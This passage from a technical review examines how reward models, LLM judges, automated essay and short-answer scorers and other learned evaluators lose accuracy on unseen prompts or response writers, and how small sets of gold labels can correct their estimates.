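| Llama, 1B | 81.3% | 80.8% | 75.6% | 75.3% |
| Qwen, 1.5B | 84.2% | 84.2% | 78.0% | 77.8% |
| Llama, 3B | 84.8% | 84.0% | 81.0% | 80.5% |
| Qwen, 3B | 85.0% | 85.3% | 79.6% | 79.4% |

New prompts reduced performance by about 0.3 points on average, while responses from new language models reduced it by about 5.3. When both were new, the drop was close to the sum of the two. Hong and colleagues conclude that preference data need responses from a variety of language models.

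However, the unseen prompts were a random sample from the same collection, not new families, so the second column measures interpolation, and we would expect a loss near zero. The experiment compares a real change of writers with almost no change in the kind of prompt. It shows that an evaluator can fail on new writers while interpolating well across prompts, which matters for the publisher's news summaries, but it doesn't show whether new writers or new prompt families cause the larger loss.

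Some of the loss on new writers may also arise because their responses are harder to rank. The original 17 models range from GPT-4 to much weaker systems such as Alpaca-7B, so many pairs should be easy to order. The four new writers are all small models and may produce responses of more similar quality. To check this, Hong and colleagues could have trained another reward model on the new writers' responses and tested it on the same pairs. If it also scored about 79%, novelty wouldn't explain the loss. Difficulty may not explain all of it either, because the two 3B reward models did about equally well on familiar writers but lost 3.8 and 5.4 points on the new ones.

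Other experiments have used larger prompt changes. Lin and colleagues, who moved reward models from Reddit posts to news articles, also tested a response shift. They kept the UltraFeedback prompts but had two versions of Llama-3-8B, one with further preference training, write new responses. Explicit reward models again did better than implicit ones, but this compared designs and doesn't establish which shift is worse. The explicit models that Razin and colleagues trained on mathematics fell to about 50% on chat and code, a far greater loss than any in the table.

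Both the prompts and the responses changed in that collapse, so it doesn't show that prompts matter more. A chat answer looks very different from a worked solution, whoever writes it. In practice, a new prompt family usually changes the responses too, since summaries of contracts contain terms and structures that summaries of news don't. Labels on the new family cover both changes.

### A penalty on the average score

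Hong and colleagues traced the loss on unfamiliar data to the hidden states that the scoring layer reads. The score can be written as a product:

r(x,y) = ‖W‖ × ‖h‖ × cos ψ

Here W is the scoring layer's weight vector, h is the hidden state, the double bars denote length, and ψ is the angle between W and h. The length of W stayed close to 1 during training, so the model widened the score gaps mostly by changing the hidden states. The lengths of these states grew more varied and fell in different ranges for familiar and unfamiliar data. Hong and colleagues think this makes a model overconfident on its training data and unreliable elsewhere.

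Their remedy, batch-wise sum-to-zero regularisation, adds a penalty to the usual loss:

total loss = Bradley-Terry loss + λ × (average score in the batch)²

The average covers both responses to every prompt in the batch, and λ was 0.001 in the four-cell experiment. Hong and colleagues argue that the penalty restrains each extreme score in proportion to its size, but this doesn't follow from the formula. Scores of +10 and −10 average to zero and incur no penalty. When the average isn't zero, the penalty pushes every score in the batch in the same direction with equal force. Over random batches of n pairs, its expected value is

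μ² + v/n

where μ is the average of all scores and v is the variance between prompts of the midpoint of their two scores. The gap between the two responses doesn't appear. The penalty directly restrains only the offsets that Bradley-Terry training leaves free, so any benefit to pairwise accuracy must arise indirectly, through the way the network learns.

Still, hidden-state lengths varied less with the penalty, and accuracy rose a little. Averaged over the four reward models and converted as before, the gain was about half a point on new prompts or new writers alone, and three quarters of a point when both were new. Most of the loss on new writers remained. Two alternative losses support part of the explanation. One that pushes scores further apart did worse than standard training, but so did one that removes the effect of the scores' size altogether.

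*BaseReward* (2025) tests a related but stricter penalty on a reward model for images and text. This penalty squares the sum of the two scores in each pair, which pulls every prompt's midpoint towards zero. The developers tried weights of up to 0.1 and left the penalty out of their default training. Forcing midpoints together could also discard useful information. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski subtracted from each score the average score of other responses to the same prompt, which left every ranking within a prompt unchanged. But the 30% of responses that scored highest across all prompts were then less helpful than the top 30% under the original scores. The drop occurred for all six reward models in their main comparison and ranged from 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4.

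Hong and colleagues then used their 3B Qwen reward models to train a smaller language model by reinforcement learning. With the standard reward model, the ArmoRM score of the responses stopped improving about halfway through, an early sign of overoptimisation, while with the penalised one it kept rising. The training method, RLOO, compared two responses to each prompt, so any reward offset shared by both would have cancelled out. The improvement must therefore have come from better reward gaps between responses, even though the penalty doesn't act on those gaps directly.

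In a final experiment, they used the penalty to train an 8B Llama reward model on 80,000 public preference pairs. They tested it on RM-Bench, a benchmark whose hard pairs differ subtly.

| Penalty weight λ | Hard pairs | Normal pairs | Easy pairs | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.8% | 74.0% | 88.4% | 70.1% |
| 0.0001 | 47.9% | 74.3% | 87.4% | 69.9% |
| 0.001 | 52.1% | 73.5% | 85.0% | 70.2% |
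| 0.01 | 55.7% | 72.5% | 81.9% | 70.0% |

The penalty raised accuracy on hard pairs and lowered it on easy ones, leaving overall accuracy unchanged. Hong and colleagues consider this a good trade-off because the benchmark's creators found that accuracy on hard pairs best predicts how well a language model performs after training against the evaluator, while accuracy on easy pairs barely predicts it.

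A language model trained with the penalised evaluator (λ = 0.001) wrote responses 39% shorter than one trained with the unpenalised evaluator. Its win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a chat benchmark that uses GPT-4 as the judge and corrects for length, was 9.0%, compared with 8.4% for the other model. The reduction in length is the clearer result, since a 0.6-point difference in win rate could easily be chance. Another team had released the unpenalised evaluator, so the two evaluators may differ in more than the penalty.

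## The case for fresh labels on every new prompt family

A publisher can estimate how good its contract summaries are without predicting whether its evaluator transfers. It can pay lawyers to judge a small random sample of the summaries, measure the evaluator's average error on that sample and correct for it. People who favour this approach think each new prompt family needs its own gold labels, however well the evaluator has done on other families.

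### Correcting an average

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe a general way to combine a few trusted labels with many machine predictions. To estimate an average, they use

corrected estimate = mean evaluator score on N unlabelled items + mean of (gold label − evaluator score) on n labelled items

An item's residual is its gold label minus its score. If the evaluator scores items too high on average, the mean residual is negative and the second term lowers the estimate.

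In an invented example, the publisher has 10,000 unlabelled contract summaries. The evaluator gives each one a score between 0 and 1, meant as the probability that a lawyer would find it acceptable, and the scores average 0.80. Lawyers then judge 100 more summaries, drawn at random from the same source. The evaluator's scores for these average 0.78, but the lawyers accept only 66. The average residual is −0.12, so the corrected estimate is 0.68. Adding 0.02 to the lawyers' 0.66 gives the same number, because the evaluator's scores suggest that the labelled summaries were slightly worse than the rest.

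The variance of the estimate has one term for each sample:

variance = (variance of scores)/N + (variance of residuals)/n

If the scores have a standard deviation of 0.3 and the residuals 0.4, the standard error is √(0.09/10,000 + 0.16/100), or about 0.04, and a 95% interval runs from 0.60 to 0.76. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from the 100 labels, so scoring another million summaries would hardly narrow the interval. Without the correction, the publisher would have reported 0.80 with a standard error of 0.003, which is probably far from the truth despite its apparent precision.

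The method requires no assumption about how accurate the evaluator is, but it depends on how the publisher collects the labels. The labelled summaries have to come from the same distribution as the unlabelled ones. If the lawyers pick short contracts because they are quicker to read, the residuals measure the evaluator's error only on short contracts. The evaluator also has to be independent of the labels. A publisher that adjusts the evaluator until it agrees with the 100 verdicts, and then uses those verdicts to measure its error, will underestimate the error. Zrnic and Candès (2023), in *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed a version for people who need the same labels for training and correction, and found it more powerful than setting some labels aside for training. The formula also treats items as independent, so 100 summaries of ten contracts would need a wider interval than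 100 summaries of different contracts.

A more accurate evaluator has less variable residuals and so saves more labels. Angelopoulos and colleagues counted how many labels a researcher would need to establish a given finding with and without predictions. With predictions, a question about protein structure took 316 labels instead of 799, and one about gene expression took 764 instead of 900. None of their examples involved judging text, but in all of them, treating the predictions as true labels gave a confidence interval that missed the right answer.

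A bad evaluator can make the estimate less precise than the labels alone would. If the scores in the contract example had nothing to do with the lawyers' verdicts, the standard error would be about 0.056, compared with 0.047 for the lawyers' 100 labels by themselves. *PPI++* (2023) deals with this by giving the evaluator's contribution a weight, λ:

estimate = mean gold label + λ × (mean score on unlabelled items − mean score on labelled items)

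With λ = 1 this is the original method, and with λ = 0 it is the average of the gold labels. The program chooses λ to minimise the variance, so a useless evaluator gets a weight near zero.

### Borrowed corrections

A correction estimated on a familiar family can be wrong for a new one. Suppose the evaluator's average residual on news summaries was −0.02. Applying this correction to the contracts gives 0.78, which is outside the interval from the contract labels. If the publisher has thousands of news labels, the correction will also have a tiny standard error, so the publisher won't be able to tell from the calculation that it is wrong.

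Existing labels can sometimes validly be reused for new items. Angelopoulos and colleagues extend their method to cases where the mix of items has changed, by giving more weight to the labelled items that are more common in the new mix. A publisher could do this if next month's news had more sport and less politics. But the method requires that gold labels follow the same pattern as before for each kind of item. It also requires that every kind of new item occurs among the labelled ones, so a sample of news summaries can't be reweighted to represent contracts.

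A different approach is to borrow the evaluator's error rates instead of its average error. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) does this for judges that give yes-or-no verdicts, using a formula from disease screening:

corrected share = (share accepted + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Sensitivity is the share of good responses that the judge accepts, and specificity is the share of bad ones that it rejects. The correction remains valid when the proportion of good responses changes, as long as the judge's verdict depends only on whether the response is good. A new prompt family can easily break that condition. Suppose a judge accepts 95% of good news summaries and rejects 80% of bad ones. If it accepts 80% of contract summaries, the formula estimates that 80% of them are good. But if the judge still accepts 95% of good contract summaries and rejects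 only half of the bad ones, because it misses omitted clauses, the true share is about 67%.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that borrowed error rates can mislead. He had two judges mark answers by two small language models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, to questions from MMLU-Pro, an exam-style benchmark. In biology, Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but the raw verdicts put Qwen about 12 points ahead. Correcting both models' scores with one shared set of error rates widened Qwen's apparent lead to 33 points with one judge and 22 with the other. Both confidence intervals excluded zero by a wide margin.

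Using *PPI++* with separate labels for each model identified the right winner but overstated its lead, at 13 to 15 points. Three of the four intervals missed the true difference. Fiedler links this to the judges' poor quality in biology. An unlucky split of the questions could also explain it, since all four estimates appear to share the same split. Either way, fresh labels worked much better than borrowed ones but didn't fully solve the problem.

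Fiedler borrowed judges' error rates only between models, but his results also suggest that borrowing them between subjects would be risky. He measures a judge's quality by sensitivity plus specificity minus one, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one. On Gemma's answers, one judge scored 0.40 in mathematics and 0.09 in biology, and the other scored 0.64 and 0.18. Both judges also did worse in biology on Qwen's answers, though by much less. Error rates from mathematics would therefore have been wrong for biology, and more so for Gemma than for Qwen.

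In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) take a middle position, arguing that developers may reuse a correction if they test it in each new setting. They had five systems answer 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena. A cheap model, GPT-4.1 nano, scored the responses, and GPT-5 supplied the gold labels. They used one system's responses to fit a conversion from GPT-4.1 nano's scores to GPT-5's, then checked whether its average error was zero on the other four. The conversion passed for three systems, including a much larger model. It failed for the fourth, which was designed to give unhelpful answers and whose quality it overestimated by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the test fails, they recommend collecting new labels for the conversion or declining to report a quality level.

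All five systems answered the same prompts, so the experiment tests a shift in responses, not a new prompt family. The check would work the same way for contracts. Landesberg and Narayan also found that their conversion depends on the proportion of good responses. In a separate experiment on human preferences, they changed the share of one outcome in the labelled data from about half to 30% or 70%, and the estimates were off by 0.14, though the screening formula stayed close to the truth. A new family can therefore invalidate a borrowed conversion just because it is harder for the summariser, even if the judge makes the same kinds of mistake.

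### How many labels a family needs

Landesberg and Narayan suggest 50 to 200 labels per setting for such a check. With residuals as variable as in the contract example, a test on 100 labels would detect an average error of 0.12 about 85% of the time, but an error of 0.05 only about a quarter of the time. Detecting the smaller error with 80% probability would take about 500 labels. A correction that passes a test on 100 labels may therefore still be wrong by enough to matter when two systems have similar scores.

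In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) recommends at least 30 labels for each condition, and his software gives no corrected results with fewer than 15. In the contract example, 30 labels would leave a margin of error of about ±0.14, and reducing it to ±0.03 would take nearly 700 labels.

Arawjo also gives a formula for how much the evaluator's scores add to the labels:

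effective number of labels = n / (1 − ρ²(1 − n/N))

Here ρ is the correlation between the evaluator's scores and the gold labels, and N is the total number of items. In the contract example ρ² is about 0.29, so the 100 labels are worth about 141. Arawjo concludes from simulations that ρ² should be at least 0.4 and that a judge with ρ² below 0.2 isn't worth using. At 0.4, 100 labels would be worth about 166.

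The method depends on the correlation within the new family, so transfer still matters. If the evaluator ranks contract summaries badly, the correction still protects the publisher from a false average, but nearly all of the information comes from the lawyers' labels. The method therefore saves the fewest labels on the families where the evaluator transfers worst.

A judge that agrees well with humans still needs the correction. Arawjo simulated biased judges scoring groups that were really equal. One judge, giving yes-or-no verdicts, had a Cohen's kappa of 0.81, which researchers often call "almost perfect" agreement. Yet tests on its raw scores found a false difference about 37% of the time instead of the intended 5%. With enough scores, even a small bias towards one group makes the difference look statistically significant.

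### Individual verdicts

Correcting an evaluator's average score with a constant offset doesn't change how it ranks responses. Subtracting 0.12 from the score of every contract summary would make the average about right, but it wouldn't change which summary best-of-n sampling selects or what a language model trained against the evaluator learns to write.

The corrected scores could also be wrong for most summaries. The error of 0.12 might come mainly from a few summaries that omit a limit on liability and get very high scores anyway. Subtracting 0.12 from every score would then make the scores of good summaries too low and leave those of the bad ones far too high. Landesberg and Narayan point out that an average residual of zero can hide errors that cancel out, and suggest checking the residuals separately in ten bands of scores. This finds some of the errors, but 100 labels leave only ten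 in each band.

To improve the verdicts themselves, the publisher has to change the evaluator, for example by adding the new labels to its training data. The publisher then needs other labels, or a method such as that of Zrnic and Candès, to measure how well the retrained evaluator does.

### Essays under a new marking scheme

One experiment on training with extra labels comes from essay scoring, where most research on generalisation changes the essay question and keeps the criteria the same. *When Rubrics Change* (Ashok Kumar, Wittawatolarn and colleagues, 2026) instead changes the marking scheme. It uses 500 argumentative essays by American school students. People marked each essay under six schemes, each with five levels from 0 to 4. The schemes cover skills such as using counterarguments and judging the strength of evidence.

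The six schemes form three pairs, one for each broader skill. The researchers held out one pair at a time, trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on the other four schemes, and tested it on the held-out pair. The model received an essay and the text of a scheme, then wrote a justification and a level. The researchers used a fifth of the essays for testing and compared three ways of treating those essays in training. In the first, the model never saw them. In the second, it trained on them with levels that an earlier version of the model had assigned under the four training schemes. In the third, it trained on them with human marks, again only under those four schemes.

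The researchers also tried adding six traits, such as how clearly the essay states its claim and how well it connects evidence to that claim. They are meant to be useful under any of the schemes. GPT-4.1 labelled the traits, and nobody checked its labels against human ones. The table compares the model without traits to a version that had to predict the trait values before giving a level. Macro F1, the main measure, combines missed cases and false alarms for each level and gives rare levels as much weight as common ones.

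| Test essays in training | No traits: accuracy | No traits: macro F1 | Predicting traits: accuracy | Predicting traits: macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | 39.9% | 0.353 | 43.6% | 0.403 |
| Model's own marks, old schemes | 41.2% | 0.376 | 41.6% | 0.383 |
| Human marks, old schemes | 47.0% | 0.431 | 49.5% | 0.415 |

Without traits, human marks on the test essays raised macro F1 by 0.078, even though the marks came from other schemes. The smaller gain from the model's own marks could be due to chance (p = 0.109). Predicting traits helped most when the test essays were absent from training, raising macro F1 by 0.050. However, this was the best of four ways of using traits, and two of the others did worse than using none, so part of the gain may be luck. With human marks, the best version with traits scored 0.433, practically the same as the 0.431 without traits.

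General-purpose models given the new scheme, with no training on essays, did about as well. GPT-5 reached 53.2% accuracy and a macro F1 of 0.450, and GPT-5-mini reached 49.2% and 0.410. The untrained Llama model had a macro F1 of only 0.222, so training on old schemes did improve its performance on new ones.

These results are only indirect evidence for fresh labels. They show that labelling the new texts under the old criteria helps an evaluator apply new criteria to them, but they don't show how much labels under the new criteria would add. The main comparison also has no matching result on familiar schemes, so it can't give a transfer gap, and there were only three held-out skills. Still, the best system in the comparison chose the wrong level for nearly half of the essays. A school reporting average marks under a new scheme would be unwise to rely on any of these models without some human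 marks under that scheme.

### Cost, hidden families and missing gold labels

The number of labels grows quickly when a publisher has several families and several systems. An evaluator can score one summariser too high and not another, so comparing them requires labels on summaries from each. With 20 families, three summarisers and 100 labels for each combination, the publisher would need 6,000 labels, more than the 5,000 it used to train its evaluator in the earlier invented example. Landesberg and Narayan report that labelling 5% of responses was enough to rank 99% of pairs of systems correctly, at a fourteenth of the cost of labelling everything. However, their gold labels came from GPT-5, at about 16 times the price of the cheap judge. Lawyers cost far more than GPT-5, and their time may be what limits the number of labels.

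A new family can also go unrecognised. Suppose some customers begin uploading leases, and the publisher files them under contracts. Labels from before the change don't measure how well the evaluator judges leases. Automatic detection is too unreliable to catch the change, at least with the energy score that LeVine and colleagues tested. A better safeguard is to keep labelling a small random sample of everything the evaluator scores. The overall average then stays correct for the current mix of documents, even if nobody has noticed the leases. But a random sample can easily miss a rare family. If leases make up 1% of the summaries, a sample of 100 has a 37% chance of containing none, and one or two would be too few to show how well the evaluator judges them.

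The most serious difficulty is that people can't always supply reliable gold labels. If the lawyers' mistakes are random and cancel out on average, they only widen the interval. Shared mistakes do more harm. If the lawyers are short of time and overlook missing clauses in fluent summaries, as the evaluator does, their verdicts will agree with the evaluator's, the average residual will be close to zero, and the evaluator will pass the check. The corrected figure is then a good estimate of how many summaries hurried lawyers would accept, which isn't what the publisher wanted to know. Arawjo advises combining a judge with human labels only where the task is defined well enough for people to agree substantially, but agreement doesn't rule out an error that they all make.

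Using a stronger model for the gold labels, as Landesberg and Narayan did, makes them cheaper, but the publisher then has to show that the stronger model is accurate on contracts. For some tasks, a later outcome could replace the expert's opinion. For example, the publisher could record which summaries led to a complaint or a missed deadline, but these records would take months to collect and would cover only the errors that somebody noticed.

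## How much accuracy is lost on unseen prompts

The publisher could decide how many contract labels to buy if it knew how much accuracy its evaluator would lose on contracts. Experiments on other evaluators have found losses ranging from almost nothing to nearly everything the evaluator had learned. The most informative experiments test one evaluator with one metric on both familiar and unseen prompts, but several prominent results come from experiments that don't do this.

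### Short answers to science questions

Software that marks students' work is a learned evaluator. The exam question is the prompt, the student's answer is the response and a human mark is the gold label. Seen and unseen prompts are easy to separate, because the training data either includes answers to a question or doesn't. Students write all the responses, so a new question doesn't also introduce a new language model with its own style.

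*SemEval-2013 Task 7* (Dzikovska, Nielsen and colleagues, 2013) was a competition that measured the loss of accuracy in steps. Each system received a question, a reference answer and a student's answer of one or two sentences, and had to label the student's answer as correct, partially correct, contradictory, irrelevant or not about the subject at all. For example, if the reference answer is that the water evaporated and left the salt, a student who writes that the water "dried up" is correct.

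The larger of the two datasets, SciEntsBank, has about 10,000 answers to 197 questions from 15 science modules. The organisers made three test sets from it. The first contains new answers to training questions. The second contains every answer to some held-out questions from modules that also appear in training. The third contains three whole modules held out from training. The table gives F1 scores averaged over the five labels, weighted by label frequency.

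| System | Unseen answers | Unseen questions | Unseen modules |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETS, second system | 0.625 | 0.356 | 0.434 |
| CoMeT | 0.598 | 0.299 | 0.252 |
| SoftCardinality | 0.537 | 0.492 | 0.471 |
| ETS, first system | 0.535 | 0.487 | 0.447 |
| Median of nine systems | 0.535 | 0.397 | 0.422 |
| Word-overlap baseline | 0.435 | 0.402 | 0.396 |
| Most common label every time | 0.260 | 0.239 | 0.249 |

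The median score was 0.138 lower on unseen questions than on unseen answers, which put it slightly below the word-overlap baseline. This drop is larger than the typical system's loss because the median score comes from a different system on each test set. When each system is compared with itself, the median loss is about 0.05 on unseen questions and 0.09 on unseen modules. Three of the nine systems did slightly better on unseen questions than on unseen answers, while CoMeT's score fell by half.

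The three systems with the best scores on familiar questions also lost the most on unseen ones. A school that chose a system by its score on familiar questions would have picked the second ETS system, which came seventh of nine on unseen questions. It came fourth on unseen modules, so the exact ranks shouldn't be given much weight. But SoftCardinality beat it on both unseen tests, despite scoring nearly 0.09 lower on the familiar one.

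The mix of labels doesn't explain the losses, since between 41% and 43% of the answers were correct in each of the three test sets. Differences in difficulty may explain some of the loss. The median was a little higher on unseen modules than on unseen questions, although new modules should be further from the training data. Perhaps the held-out questions, with only 733 answers between them, happened to be hard.

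A system can learn which words tend to appear in good answers to a particular question, but this doesn't help it mark answers to other questions. It can also learn to judge whether an answer means the same as the reference, which works for any question that has a reference. SoftCardinality's team stressed the importance of measuring text similarity, which is consistent with its small loss. But the ETS team also stressed this, and one of its systems lost 0.27.

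This test is also easier than the publisher's because the system has a reference answer, which shows what a good answer to the new question contains. A lawyer's model summary of each contract would serve the same purpose, but the publisher has no such summaries, so its evaluator would have to infer what matters in a contract.

Later language models narrowed the gap but did not close it. *Generative Language Models with Retrieval Augmented Generation for Automated Short Answer Scoring* (2024) tests a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, since superseded, on a three-label version of SciEntsBank. The system improved on the best earlier macro F1 by 9% on unseen answers, 29% on unseen questions and 22% on unseen modules. Performance was still generally lower on unseen questions and modules than on unseen answers.

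### Essays on a new question

Essay marks are ordered, so giving a 2 to an essay that deserves a 5 is worse than giving it a 4. Research on essay scoring therefore uses quadratic weighted kappa (QWK):

QWK = 1 − D_observed / D_chance

D_observed is the sum of the squared differences between the human and machine scores. D_chance is the expected sum if the same two sets of scores were paired at random. Perfect agreement gives 1, and random pairing gives 0 on average. Because the differences are squared, an error of two levels counts four times as much as an error of one level.

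QWK also depends on how much the essays vary in quality. If nearly all of them deserve a 3 or a 4, randomly paired scores differ little, so even a few errors make QWK low. Two essay questions with the same share of correct scores can therefore have quite different QWK values, which complicates comparisons between familiar and unseen questions.

Most work on scoring essays for new questions uses the ASAP dataset, which has nearly 13,000 essays by American pupils on eight questions. Ridley, He and colleagues (2020), in *Prompt Agnostic Essay Scorer*, held out one question at a time and trained on the other seven. They note that neural networks had reached results comparable to human markers on questions seen in training. Averaged across the held-out questions, one such network had a QWK of 0.435 and another 0.286.

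The researchers blamed the networks' reliance on words. One ASAP question is about the effects of computers and another about censorship in libraries. The sentences "I think computers are necessary" and "I believe censorship is useful" may be equally good, but a network trained on essays about computers has learned to associate high scores with the vocabulary of those essays. The two sentences have the same sequence of parts of speech. When the researchers gave the better network parts of speech instead of words, its average QWK rose from 0.435 to 0.490.

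General measures of writing, such as length, readability, sentence complexity and variety of vocabulary, helped more. Adding them to the word-based network raised its QWK to 0.590, but a simple model that used only these measures reached 0.64, so including the network made the scores on an unseen question worse. The researchers' own system combined the measures with parts of speech and reached 0.686.

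These results show how much an evaluator's design affects its accuracy on unseen questions, but they don't give a transfer gap, since every test in the comparison used a held-out question. The system also used the essays on the held-out question, because Ridley and colleagues rescaled each feature using its range across all essays on the same question. This rescaling needs no marks, but a school would have to collect a batch of essays before it could score any of them.

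Some of the success comes from the features used for scoring. Long essays with varied vocabulary tend to get good marks whatever the question, so a scorer can do fairly well on an unseen prompt without checking whether the essay answers it.

Five years later, agreement on the overall score had hardly improved. In *Towards Prompt Generalization*, Do, Park and colleagues (2025) gave their scorer both the original essay and a grammar-corrected version, so that it could learn from grammatical errors, which don't depend on the prompt. In their comparison, the 2020 system had a QWK of 0.657 on the overall score and the best version of the new one had 0.670. Agreement on separate traits, such as content, organisation and word choice, improved more, with the average QWK rising from 0.527 to 0.591.

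The grammar corrections account for little of that rise. A system that some of the same researchers published in 2023 had already reached 0.586. Adding the corrections to an otherwise similar scorer raised its trait average from 0.560 to 0.570, a gain smaller than the spread between training runs. Conventions, which covers spelling and punctuation, should be among the traits that depend least on the question, but its QWK was still the lowest of any trait after rising from 0.357 to 0.472 over the five years. So an unfamiliar topic can't be the only reason for low scores on unseen questions.

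The two story questions had trait averages of 0.469 and 0.498, compared with 0.590 to 0.665 for the other six. The training data for each included only one other story question, so the low averages suggest that an evaluator needs similar families in its training data. But they may reflect which traits people marked on the story questions, since the 2020 system did better on the overall mark for one of these questions (0.724) than for five of the other seven.

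### Two training questions and eight new ones

Gayed (2026) found in *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* that a large language model trained on two essay questions did about equally well on eight others. The model, Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters, was trained on 480 essays on whether cooperation matters more today than it used to, and on whether students should choose subjects out of interest or for a career. Without changing the model, Gayed then had it mark 12,100 essays from TOEFL, an English test used in university admissions, on eight questions that were not in its training data.

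The public TOEFL data give only a low, medium or high band for each essay, so Gayed converted the model's scores to the same bands. The model chose the right band for 77.8% of the essays, was one band off for 2,685 and was two bands off for 2. The squared differences add up to 2,693, compared with about 9,048 if the same bands were paired at random, which gives a QWK of 1 − 2,693/9,048, or 0.70. QWK on individual questions ranged from 0.677 to 0.730, and the share of correct bands varied no more between questions than chance could explain (p = 0.29). The model was no more accurate on two questions with themes close to the training questions than on the rest.

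The results support the claim that the model did about equally well on all eight unseen questions. They do not establish Gayed's stronger conclusion that it generalised "with little measurable degradation", because comparing unseen questions with each other would not reveal a loss of the same size on all of them.

The nearest figure for familiar questions is a QWK of 0.828, from Gayed's earlier test of the same model design on 360 essays. That test compared scores in half-point steps instead of three bands, and the model had trained on only 120 essays, so the difference between 0.83 and 0.70 doesn't measure the accuracy lost on unseen questions. Gayed attributes the difference to the harder evaluation, which is possible but untested. The 360 essays have detailed human scores, so converting those scores and the model's to bands would give a much better comparison with very little work.

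Gayed also criticises an earlier evaluation by Liu, Lu and Qi (2025), who reported a QWK of 0.81 on the same three-band scale. They trained their models on 3,192 TOEFL essays and tested them on others from the same collection. Both sets of essays answered the same eight questions, so the result measures accuracy on questions the models had seen in training. The difference between 0.81 and 0.70 may not be due to unseen questions, because Liu, Lu and Qi also used different language models and nearly seven times as many training essays, either of which could account for it.

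The TOEFL result counts as transfer between prompt families only if each question is treated as its own family. All ten questions ask for an argumentative essay in the same examination, and the model received the same marking scheme each time, so they form a single family if families are defined by task and marking scheme. Ashok Kumar and colleagues ran a stricter test of transfer, in which the marking scheme itself was new.

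The model's errors varied more with the writer's first language than with the question. Among essays in the medium band, its accuracy ranged from 82% to 90% across the eight questions, but from 64% for German speakers to 92% for Japanese speakers. Within every band, it gave higher scores to speakers of European languages than to speakers of East Asian ones. This could be a bias, but each band covers a range of scores, so the German speakers' medium essays could also have been better than the Japanese speakers'. If it is a bias, a small gap between questions would be weak evidence that the model will stay accurate when a school's applicants come from different countries than before.

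### Predicting whether an AI system will succeed

Predictors of AI performance sometimes lose much more accuracy on new tasks than these essay scorers seem to. One that Johnson and Abshire trained did little better than chance on new microscope tests, but its only inputs were a short list of settings. A predictor that takes the question itself as input might do better.

*Query-Dependent Prompt Evaluation and Optimization with Offline Inverse RL* (Sun, Hüyük and van der Schaar, 2023) introduces Prompt-OIRL, which predicts whether a given language model would answer an arithmetic question correctly with a particular instruction, such as "Let's think step by step". It does this without running the language model. It learns from records of past successes and failures, using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of the question and the instruction.

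The researchers tested the evaluator on new questions, first with instructions from its training data and then with ten new instructions. The table gives its accuracy after training with five instructions. MAWPS and SVAMP contain simple word problems, while GSM8K problems require several steps.

| Language model | Dataset | Familiar instructions | New instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | MAWPS | 96.0% | 80.3% |
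| GPT-3.5 | SVAMP | 96.2% | 86.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | GSM8K | 65.6% | 64.8% |
| LLaMA-2, 7B | MAWPS | 79.5% | 65.8% |
| LLaMA-2, 7B | SVAMP | 80.0% | 65.5% |
| LLaMA-2, 7B | GSM8K | 72.6% | 64.7% |
| TigerBot, 13B | MAWPS | 95.0% | 49.6% |
| TigerBot, 13B | SVAMP | 73.8% | 70.7% |
| TigerBot, 13B | GSM8K | 64.6% | 64.3% |

One method lost between 0.3 and 45.4 points of accuracy, even though each comparison used the same kind of arithmetic question throughout. Some of the smallest losses are probably small because the predictor had learned little to begin with. For GPT-3.5 on GSM8K with new instructions, the predictor's precision (the share of its predicted successes that were real) was 64.8%, the same as its accuracy. The two figures would also match if the predictor always forecast success.

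The largest loss, for TigerBot on MAWPS, also seems to have a special explanation. Precision rose from 59% to 80% while accuracy fell by nearly half. That would happen if TigerBot usually failed with the training instructions but often succeeded with the new ones, and the predictor kept predicting failure. Because the success rate had changed, a predictor that relied on the old rate would be wrong even if it still ranked the questions sensibly.

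Sun and colleagues also tested how well the predictor transfers from one dataset to another. They used it to choose an instruction for each MAWPS question and measured how often GPT-3.5 then answered correctly. The predictor's advantage is this accuracy minus the accuracy from always using the single instruction that worked best on its training data.

| Predictor trained on | Success with its choices | Success with one fixed instruction | Advantage |
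|---|---|---|---|
| MAWPS | 89.4% | 71.8% | 17.7 points |
| SVAMP | 79.0% | 71.6% | 7.4 points |
| GSM8K | 71.5% | 69.3% | 2.2 points |

These success rates are for GPT-3.5, so they don't measure the predictor's accuracy or its transfer gap. They show that the predictor lost most of its usefulness when it was trained on a different dataset, though it lost less between the two sets of simple problems. When it was trained on GSM8K, its choices were no better than the single instruction that worked best on MAWPS.

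### New wording and new tasks for robots

Krack, Jülg and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding DINO*, trained a small evaluator on about two dozen simulated robot tasks, such as opening a door or pressing a button. Given two camera images of the scene and a written goal, the evaluator scores how well the task is going. It learns from pairs of moments, as a reward model learns from pairs of responses. The simulator calculates the gold label, an exact reward, from the true state of the scene, so human disagreement doesn't affect the results.

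Rewording the goal lowered the evaluator's pairwise accuracy by 0.2 points. The researchers had expected little loss, because the evaluator had seen several phrasings of each goal in training and relied on a pretrained language model that represents paraphrases similarly.

A learned evaluator had learned to judge opening drawers and closing doors and windows, but not closing drawers. Its pairwise accuracy fell from 93% to 51%, about the same as random guessing, when it was tested on closing a drawer.

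Krack and colleagues attribute the fall to the labels. The simulator's reward for closing the drawer is mostly all or nothing, while the evaluator had learned to predict gradual progress. When the robot moves at random, the true reward is nearly always zero, so any progress the evaluator predicts rarely has a true reward to match. The ranking held up better when an expert program controlled the robot, with Kendall's tau falling from 0.94 to 0.72.

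The explanation is convincing for Kendall's tau, but less so for pairwise accuracy. The researchers' main accuracy test counted only pairs whose rewards differed. If they did the same here, most of the remaining pairs would compare a moment of success with one of failure, and an evaluator that recognised a closed drawer should have got many of them right. But even on familiar tasks, the evaluator had made more mistakes on pairs with very different rewards, because the scenes can look almost identical. With only one held-out task, we can't tell whether the evaluator would do as badly on others.

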